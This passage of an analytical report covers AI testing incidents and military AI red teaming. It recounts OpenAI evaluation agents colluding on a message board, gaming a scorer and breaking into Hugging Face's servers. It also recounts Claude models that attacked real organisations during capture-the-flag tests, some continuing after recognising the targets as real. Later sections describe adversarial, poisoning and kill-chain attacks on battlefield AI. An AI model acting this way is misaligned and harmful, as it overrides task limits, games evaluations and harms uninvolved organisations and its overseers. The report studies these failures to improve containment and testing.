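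The human experts weren't obviously reliable either. One estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger. Agreement between the two groups wouldn't prove much, since there are no data to check either against.

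Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the comparisons between scenarios and steps are more useful, and that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. They seem right about publishing numbers, since a verbal rating would have hidden the fault in the espionage result. Their models assume that attackers get past an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. The models may also understate rare catastrophes.

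All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so a company could fill in every number correctly and still have no estimate for an attack that starts inside its own test laboratory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a security test with 898 tasks, each requiring an AI agent to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on several models, chiefly a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI left off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the most that the models could do.

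The test was designed on the assumption that each agent was sealed in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access or contact with other agents. The agents could install software from a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report lists the risks that the controls were meant to address, among them uncontrolled outbound traffic and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. The threat model therefore covered the tested system as a source of unwanted traffic, but not as hundreds of agents working together as intruders.

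In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a test application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

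A threat model should include the attacker's goal, which here was a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Some were probably impossible. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the right flag by cheating and believed the scorer would reject it. The scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag, and the attack earned them nothing.

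The agents' cooperation also breaks an assumption in SaferAI's models, which treat each attempt as independent. If one agent in the toy case worked out how to complete the third step and told the others, the probability at that step would rise from 0.4 to nearly 1 for the rest. Fifty attempts would then yield about 5 successes instead of 2, even though no single agent had become more capable. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone.

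Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted API credits and used about $400,000 of them. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Because they had about 1,300 transcripts, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their counts may be inaccurate, but their main findings agree with OpenAI's own.

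People at OpenAI noticed trouble well before the break-in. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its security tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

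OpenAI then withdrew ExploitGym, locked away the research model and moved risky work into stricter sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

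According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the monitor because the company improved it by studying this incident. The defences against prompt injection also looked strong against attacks that their designers already knew. OpenAI now plans to have its own AI agents continuously red team its research systems, which would be a fairer test if those agents try routes that the July agents didn't.

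### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to go through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations.

The models were playing capture-the-flag, the same kind of exercise as ExploitGym, in environments run by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag.

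| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Credentials and several hundred rows of data at a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran a malicious software package it had published, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then used | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
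| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic points out that the newest model behaved best, but adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also faced different situations, and the newest one stopped only after it had broken in.

Anthropic's roadmap names harm by its own models as a danger, but the design of these tests did not reflect that. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company, and the environment seemed low-risk because it contained nothing real. Anthropic now says it has to change how it models such threats, because a capable agent is dangerous even in an environment with nothing sensitive in it.

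Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of showing the problem. But the risk was concentrated in a few badly configured exercises, so a larger random sample would have been a poor way to find it. Checking the network connections before the tests began would have taken less work.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, blaming the set-up more than the models. In a later, harsher assessment, it acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The two explanations are compatible, since a sealed network would have protected the three organisations and a more cautious model would have stopped sooner. The later one matters more for threat modelling, because it means the company can't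 count on its audits to identify which models need the strongest containment.

A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that the first incident went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic's account largely supports this. The company began the review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

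Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it had confirmed that it would restart testing, with new rules for outside testers and 150 product engineers temporarily moved to work mainly on security. It also added a test that recreates the original mistake by giving the model a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. The model passes by giving up, which ordinary capability tests count as failure.

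Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

### Rules of engagement for a model

A human red team signs its rules of engagement before it starts, and its members can lose their jobs or go to prison for breaking them. In a capability test, the model is both the red team and the system under test. The testers don't yet know whether it will stay within limits, so they can't rely on its obedience to protect outsiders.

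Written limits may still help. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software it supplies to customers could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, and many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack although they realised it was outside their task.

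The technical limits therefore have to hold even when the model ignores the written ones. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls for each purpose. If two controls each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail at the same time once in 10,000. If both depend on the same server, one flaw can defeat both, and an agent that searches for weaknesses for hours is likely to find it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

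Capability thresholds that govern only release apply too late to prevent breaches during testing. A company tests a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and removes the model's safeguards to get an accurate result. The model may therefore be at its most dangerous during the test. It is safer to contain each new model as if it had already crossed the threshold, and to relax the controls if the results justify it. The drawback is that tests without internet access are less realistic and may underestimate what a model can do.

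Someone also needs the authority to stop a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and diagnosed the problem correctly, but no rule required them to stop the run. The 30-minute limit now does, though it also interrupts some harmless experiments.

Companies will also need to learn from incidents that never reach the news. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

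## What US rules require when autonomous weapons are tested

AI companies mostly write their own rules for testing dangerous models. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, requires tests against an enemy who adapts. The Department's test teams have also attacked its ordinary weapons through the weapons' computers. Their results give some idea of how much a testing rule achieves.

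### Breaking into ordinary weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found mission-critical security flaws in nearly every major weapon programme under development that was in operational testing between 2012 and 2017 (*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, 2018). The testers mostly used simple tools. One team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team made its own message appear on users' screens. Several programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default password, so the testers looked it up online.

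A test official told GAO that the time taken to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months on it. The defenders' failure to notice or respond to attacks is stronger evidence of weakness. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to imitate a denial-of-service attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. In another test, the intrusion detector picked up the team, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red.

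Flaws found in testing weren't always fixed. When one programme was retested, it had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from the previous assessment, and the test team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed the contractor for not applying it.

Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems no team had tested. Others rejected their test results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra access makes up for limits on time and budget that an enemy doesn't face. Their reply seems right for a test lasting days. One team had only 41 hours with a system, and another couldn't test the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it. The tests that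 GAO reviewed also didn't cover counterfeit parts, which an enemy could introduce into the supply chain.

GAO chose the test reports and the nine programme offices it visited, so its examples don't show how common each problem was. Programmes may also have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests probably missed others, because a test team with little time looks for the easiest way in and ignores the rest.

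By 2018 the US Department of Defense had had cybersecurity policies for decades but had only recently started applying them to weapons. A 2014 memorandum required operational tests of major weapons to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. In 2015 the Department revised its survivability requirement so that weapons had to keep working in a degraded cyber environment, and in 2017 it required cybersecurity for all programmes throughout their lives. Autonomous weapons are subject to these requirements and to further rules of their own.

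### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The version that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Whenever either kind uses force, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase the Directive doesn't define.

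The rules aim to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. The Directive's definition of failure includes coding errors and operators' mistakes as well as jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks, so testers have to consider both accidents and deliberate attacks on the weapon. Under the same definition, a weapon cannot pass simply by never firing. It must keep the risk of unintended engagements acceptable while still doing its job.

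The main testing requirements apply whichever purchasing route a weapon takes:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Engineers verify both, with repeated cyber tests |
| Realism | The weapon goes through realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour |
| The enemy | Testing gives sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries |
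| Limits | The weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator |
| Interference | The design includes protection against tampering and cyber-attack |
| AI components | Tests check that the AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it rapidly with new data |
| Changes | Further tests confirm that changes have not weakened critical safety features |

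The line about adaptive adversaries is the closest the Directive comes to requiring a red team. This standard is demanding, as most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed against attackers who adapted. But the Directive doesn't specify how skilled the mock enemy should be, what it should know about the weapon or how long it should have to attack. Programme officials and testers argued over the same points in the cyber tests.

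The 2012 text from the Department of Defense stated that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Under the 2023 text, they should "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre (2023), who directs studies at the think tank CNAS, called a softer requirement. The new version also limits the adversaries to those using "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which gives a programme office grounds to dismiss an unfavourable red-team result as impractical.

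However, no amount of testing could have met the "ensure" standard. If testers choose 300 engagements at random from the conditions a weapon will meet, and it makes no unintended attack in any of them, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without an error. "Sufficient confidence" is therefore more accurate, but it needs a number, and the Directive gives none. The Directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which suggests that the Department had no general thresholds in 2023.

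Even 3,000 random tests would be a poor substitute for testing by someone who looks for the weapon's mistakes, as an enemy would. A weapon might always make a mistake in one situation, such as a particular arrangement of decoys beside a road, that comes up in 1 of every 200 random tests. There is about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that 300 random tests would miss this situation entirely. An enemy who discovers it could set up the decoys on every road, which could raise the error rate in battle far above the 0.5% average.

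### When a weapon changes

After the first operational test, the rules for retesting a weapon depend partly on its operating states. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. If an update adds a state for flying home in fog, testers have to examine the drone's behavior in that state. If an update lets the drone go straight from tracking to attacking, it changes the possible transitions between states, and the whole weapon may need another operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently judges whether weapons work, decides how much testing these changes need.

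This scheme suits software with clear rules better than it suits a learned model. Engineers could retrain the drone's image classifier without adding a state or a transition, and the drone might then mistake buses for missile launchers. The Department of Defense would still require "appropriate" tests, as it does after any change, but the Directive gives less guidance on what those tests should cover.

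The requirements for rapid reprogramming and for testing can also conflict. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If an enemy finds a decoy that works, troops will want a retrained model within days. But the results of earlier tests may not apply to the retrained model, so it may need new tests. Automated tests in simulation, which the Directive requires whenever feasible, can make retesting faster if the simulation is realistic.

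The armed service that owns the weapon must also provide for monitoring after it enters use. A change in the design or the operating environment may require more tests. Monitoring and retesting matter against an adaptive enemy because a weapon can become less reliable even if no one alters it.

### Who approves the weapon, and which weapons skip the review

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the plans for testing. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials check that the tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions,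 including possible enemy action. Each stage also includes a legal review.

A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The threat model is therefore part of the approval, and a drone approved for use against an enemy without jammers would need new approvals if it were adapted for use against one that has them.

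Four groups don't need the senior review:

| Weapon | Condition for the exemption |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously |
| Defence of occupied bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles | An operator supervises, and the weapon engages equipment to stop sudden or mass attacks |
| Defence of deployed vehicles or vessels without a crew | An operator supervises, and the weapon engages equipment |
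| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons | They act only against equipment |

The second exemption exists because an operator may not have time to approve each target when a gun must stop twenty incoming missiles. Supervision may then mean little more than being able to switch the gun off. The exemptions cover only the review, so exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules.

The Directive also does not cover certain other systems, including mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. Nor does it cover systems that are not weapons, which could include a program that recommends targets to a human planner. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

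In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so the weapon must still be tested. But it removes the check in which senior officials outside the programme verify that the testing has been done. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked the US to make the reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. The Directive doesn't require the Department to publish the reviews or the waivers.

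### From rules to test methods

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reprints the Directive's testing rules and suggests ways to meet them. It also recommends the same principles for autonomous systems without weapons. Unlike the Directive, the guidebook is not binding on programme managers.

The guidebook gives several reasons why an enemy might find autonomous systems easy to exploit. They often rely on datalinks that an enemy can cut or use to send false information. Their learned components are vulnerable to evasion attacks. If no human is watching a system, nobody may notice when the information it receives makes no sense. A system can therefore perform well in early, tightly controlled tests and fail in realistic ones.

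Five of the methods it lists bear directly on this problem. A drone that searches a fixed area for missile launchers shows how each might work:

| Method | General idea | Possible use on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Testers try to make the system fail | Put out decoys and jam the datalink |
| Boundary search | Software varies the conditions to find where behaviour changes sharply | Dim the light in a simulation until the drone confuses buses with launchers |
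| Failure-path testing | Testers trigger a fault and follow its consequences | Cut off satellite navigation during an attack and see whether the drone breaks it off |
| Runtime assurance | A simpler monitor takes over when the main software leaves safe limits | Turn the drone back at the edge of its permitted area |
| Assurance case | Engineers set out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence | Argue that the drone will not attack outside that area |

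Boundary search helps testers deal with the large number of possible combinations of conditions. If eight conditions, such as light, rain and the angle of view, each have five levels, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Testing each one once would take 107 years at ten flights a day, or four and a half days in a simulator that runs one test a second. Boundary search would be quicker still, because it concentrates on the places where behaviour starts to change. Testers could then use their real flights for the worst cases.

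An assurance case is like an attack tree with a safety claim at the root instead of an attacker's goal. The claim that the drone won't attack outside its area might depend on two other claims, that the monitor will turn the drone back at the edge and that the monitor has the drone's correct position. If the monitor and the main software both get that position from the same satellite signal, an enemy who falsifies the signal can give both a false position. Writing out the argument makes the shared signal easier to spot, though the writers can still miss an assumption, as they can miss a branch of an attack tree.

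The guidebook recommends 13 methods for exploitable vulnerabilities and 18 for safety. Assurance cases and runtime assurance are on both lists, but adversarial testing is only on the vulnerability list, and boundary search and failure-path testing are only on the safety list. This separation is hard to justify for a weapon. If dim light at dusk makes the drone confuse buses with launchers, that is a safety problem, but it is also a vulnerability because an enemy can dim the light with smoke. A red team would save time by starting from the boundaries safety engineers have already found. STPA, a hazard analysis method that doesn't require an attacker, is on both lists and could help connect the two kinds of work.

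In the guidebook, the Department of Defense acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing whether a system can diagnose and limit its own vulnerabilities, and that tools for realistic simulation are undeveloped or in early development. The lack of realistic simulation weakens the case for boundary search, which can only find failures that the simulator reproduces. The department also acknowledges that many test staff are unfamiliar with autonomy and many AI specialists with military testing.

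The problem extends to the Directive itself, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with five ethical principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to the guidebook, there are no clear and established standards for testing an autonomous system against them. Officials who approve a weapon must therefore verify something that testers have no agreed way to measure. One example in the guidebook is a system that is in high demand for an imminent operation and might save lives if sent at once, but has shown unintended behaviour several times and has not been tested in some expected conditions. The guidebook includes the question of whether commanders can ethically use it, but no answer.

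### Staffing and oversight in 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published another review, this one of how the Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, carries out its responsible AI policy. The review covers much more than autonomous weapons, but it is relevant to them because Directive 3000.09 also requires their AI to follow the Department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in that plan were still incomplete in April 2026.

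The division in charge of the work had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. Its parent office told GAO that the others were unlikely to be filled while the office was being restructured under the under secretary for research and engineering. A council through which parts of the Department share information on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told GAO that they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter when GAO reported, and GAO warned that it might stop meeting again.

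GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the Department about 10 selected projects. Most reported taking at least first steps towards oversight and towards applying the Department's six tenets of responsible AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). But according to an NPR report, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

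Six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. A team that looks for risks should find some, so this figure isn't necessarily a bad sign. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because an autonomous weapon under the Directive can't pass its second senior review without a monitoring regime, unless it has a waiver. But that requirement may not have applied to their projects, since the 10 included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. GAO picked 10 of more than 300 projects, so the answers can't show how common these problems are.

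The tenets are also weaker than the Directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the people building AI tools understood that they were important. The Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. A GAO representative told NPR that the Department had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

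Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) covers another GAO report, from June 2026, on the Pentagon's independent testing office, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster purchasing route that skips some traditional steps. But by February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route.

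The other 95 or so may still be tested, and many may have nothing to do with autonomy. Any that are autonomous weapons must meet the Directive's testing rules, whether or not the office oversees them. But the Directive requires the office to approve test plans only for major programmes and those on its oversight list. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon can largely decide how hard the mock enemy should try.

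### The case for faster testing

The Pentagon's leaders think slow procurement is the greater danger. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. He described military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. A January memo promised an "AI-first" fighting force, and Hegseth later announced a new command focused on developing autonomous weapons.

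He has some evidence for the complaint about delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Delay can also make a test less relevant. If an enemy changes its jammers every few months, a weapon that takes two years to test may enter service with good results against jammers the enemy no longer uses. Troops also have to fight with their existing weapons while they wait for a better one.

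Critics dispute that responsible AI is a hindrance. Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, told Military Times that it should be "considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing teaches troops where a system stops working and when they shouldn't rely on it. In September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had raised their concern that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* argues that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake.

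Some of the delay has little to do with how thorough the tests are, and early testing can save time as well as find faults. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Department's policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. GAO found that the Department's policies for its two most expensive purchasing routes, one of them the middle tier, largely omitted these practices (see MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*).

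The Department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining recommendation, to formalise continuing user input in its test plans, and cited an existing policy that programmes consult fleet operators. GAO maintained all 13 recommendations.

Early testing won't settle every conflict between speed and caution. A red team can attack a prototype, but the final weapon may have a retrained model and a different sensor, and somebody has to decide how much of the testing to repeat. That decision should depend partly on the number of weapons. If 1,000 drones carry the same classifier, a decoy that fools one will probably fool most of the others, so a missed flaw can do more harm in a larger fleet, while finding it takes about the same effort. Hegseth's argument is therefore stronger for a few drones sent to a unit that urgently needs them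 than for an order of thousands.

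## DARPA's field red team for autonomous vehicles

Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, is trying to build a team that can play that role. Through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), DARPA plans to attack the AI in self-driving ground vehicles and drones outdoors, in conditions close to real use. According to Sherman (2025), in *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*, DARPA announced SABER on 29 January 2025. It invited bids that March.

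### Why a laboratory result may not carry over

By 2014, researchers had shown that they could manipulate a learned model if they controlled its input. Later studies added data poisoning, model theft and printed patterns that mislead a camera. According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, these experiments usually gave the attacker far more control than a battlefield would. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's solicitation, identifies two common assumptions: that the attacker can set the model's input directly, and that the attacker has the model's weights. An enemy who sees a drone overhead starts with neither kind of access, and also has to deal with changing light, weather, distance and viewing angle.

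A made-up example shows how much the difference between laboratory and field conditions could matter. Suppose a printed pattern hides a truck from a drone's detector in 90% of laboratory pictures but only 30% of field pictures. The drone takes ten pictures and overlooks the truck only if the pattern works in at least six. If the pictures are independent, the drone overlooks the truck more than 99% of the time at the laboratory rate and about 5% of the time at the field rate. If the enemy also needs a copy of the detector's model to design the pattern, and has a one-in-five chance of getting it, the chance at the field rate falls to about 1%.

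Pictures from the same flight share the same light and much the same angle, so they are not really independent. If the pattern always worked in either all ten pictures or none, the field figure would be 30% instead of 5%. Only a field test can show where a real drone falls between these two figures.

DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what such attacks can do in practice. That is fair for the attacks researchers tested, but a real opponent isn't limited to those. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, complains that research has focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and training pipeline around it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), his slides for prospective bidders, marks eight points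 in a typical drone's pipeline where an enemy could interfere. An enemy who interfered at several of these points might do more damage than any single laboratory attack, so the risk in the field could be lower or higher than the published results suggest.

### Earlier programmes and trials

DARPA had already spent several years working on how to defend AI against attack. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, funded defences against evasion and poisoning attacks, and a shared testbed called Armory for comparing those defences. It also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences. Most of this work used datasets and simulations. One of Bastian's slides shows existing toolkits, including that library, beside the claim that no adequate tools exist for red teaming military AI in the field.

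Paul Scharre tells the best-known story about a field test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

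Scharre heard this anecdote from a DARPA official, and it has no published error rate. It does show how little an attacker may need to know. The Marines had no access to the model's weights and only had to guess that a system trained on walking people might not recognise a moving box. Engineers could add boxes to the training data, but that would counter only one of the several tricks the Marines found in a short time.

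Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) at the University of Plymouth carried out a more systematic field study. Their paper, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, sets out a checklist called RED-AI. The red team first agrees the scope and rules of engagement with the system's owner, then builds a threat model from public and internal information. It attacks the AI, ranks the attacks by how easy they are and how much harm they do, and proposes defences. It later retests the repaired system. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that much of this follows an ordinary penetration test.

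They tried the checklist on Bauza, an experimental uncrewed boat that the university operates. Bauza can deploy sensors to support the Royal Navy's anti-submarine work. Operators control it by satellite, but the link often drops out. The boat must then either drift or carry on without a human in control, relying on its AI to avoid collisions. Attacking that AI at sea could wreck the boat, so the team put a mock-up of Bauza's software on a smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and attacked the collision model there.

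Walter and colleagues report numerous vulnerabilities, ranging from data poisoning to misleading patterns. They demonstrated selected attacks instead of trying every known method, and withheld confidential details. They describe the checklist as "highly effective", but they designed it themselves. Using a smaller stand-in boat was a sensible way to limit the danger, though it may move differently in the water and hold its camera at a different height, which could change how well a printed pattern works.

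Bastian's slides go too far in saying that operational AI red teaming "does not exist", if the Pentagon's description of an earlier trial is accurate. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes TORVICE, a trial that the US, Britain and Australia held in South Australia in late 2023. Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on robotic ground vehicles, some of which represented missile launchers. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, called this "rigorous red teaming". DARPA could reply that the trial didn't combine these methods with hacking and attacks designed for a particular model. Cooper doesn't report the trial's results, including how well the vehicles coped.

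### Teams, attacks and limits

SABER divides its participants into three teams:

| Team | Members | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors | Several build attack tools, and one combines them into a toolkit |
| 2 | Developers of existing autonomous vehicles | Supply the vehicles and support the experiments |
| 3 | Government specialists, possibly with national laboratories and research centres | Plan the exercises, carry out the attacks and measure their effects |

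Teams 1 and 3 form the red team, and Team 2 is the blue team. Team 3 has a conflict of interest because it runs the exercises and evaluates the results, while DARPA describes the programme's main score as chiefly a measure of Team 3's own performance. An independent group could recalculate the score from the raw records with little extra work.

The attacks fall into four types. Physical attacks change what the sensors detect, for example with a printed pattern. Adversarial AI exploits the weaknesses of a learned model, while cyber-attacks break into the computers that hold the model or its data. Electronic warfare uses emissions to disturb the sensors. DARPA wants the red team to link these attacks in what it calls an AI kill chain. For instance, hackers might obtain information about a model that other specialists could use to design a better physical attack.

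Every attack has to work through the AI. The red team may hack into a vehicle to steal or alter the model's weights, but it may not simply take over the steering. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, also rules out cyber-attacks on the blue team's command-and-control computers. The restriction helps DARPA measure the risk that AI adds, but a real enemy would ignore it and take the easiest route. A vehicle could do well in SABER and still have a default password that lets an intruder take over the steering, which is the kind of flaw GAO's auditors found in ordinary weapons. The Pentagon would still need its usual cyber tests to catch that.

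SABER also leaves out generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Its targets use small models that interpret sensor data, because DARPA expects military systems to use those widely in the near term. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already working on red teaming for language models but not for older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. Leaving out generative AI keeps the programme manageable, but its results will be of little use for assessing a weapon that uses a language model to plan its route or choose between orders.

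### How much the attackers know

According to the solicitation, the red team gets no access in advance, such as passwords, backdoors into the sensors or the model's weights. In its answers to bidders, however, DARPA said it will give the team general information about each vehicle and plans to experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA doesn't define "hidden-box", but it was answering a question about "no box", so the term probably means that the attackers can't even query the model.

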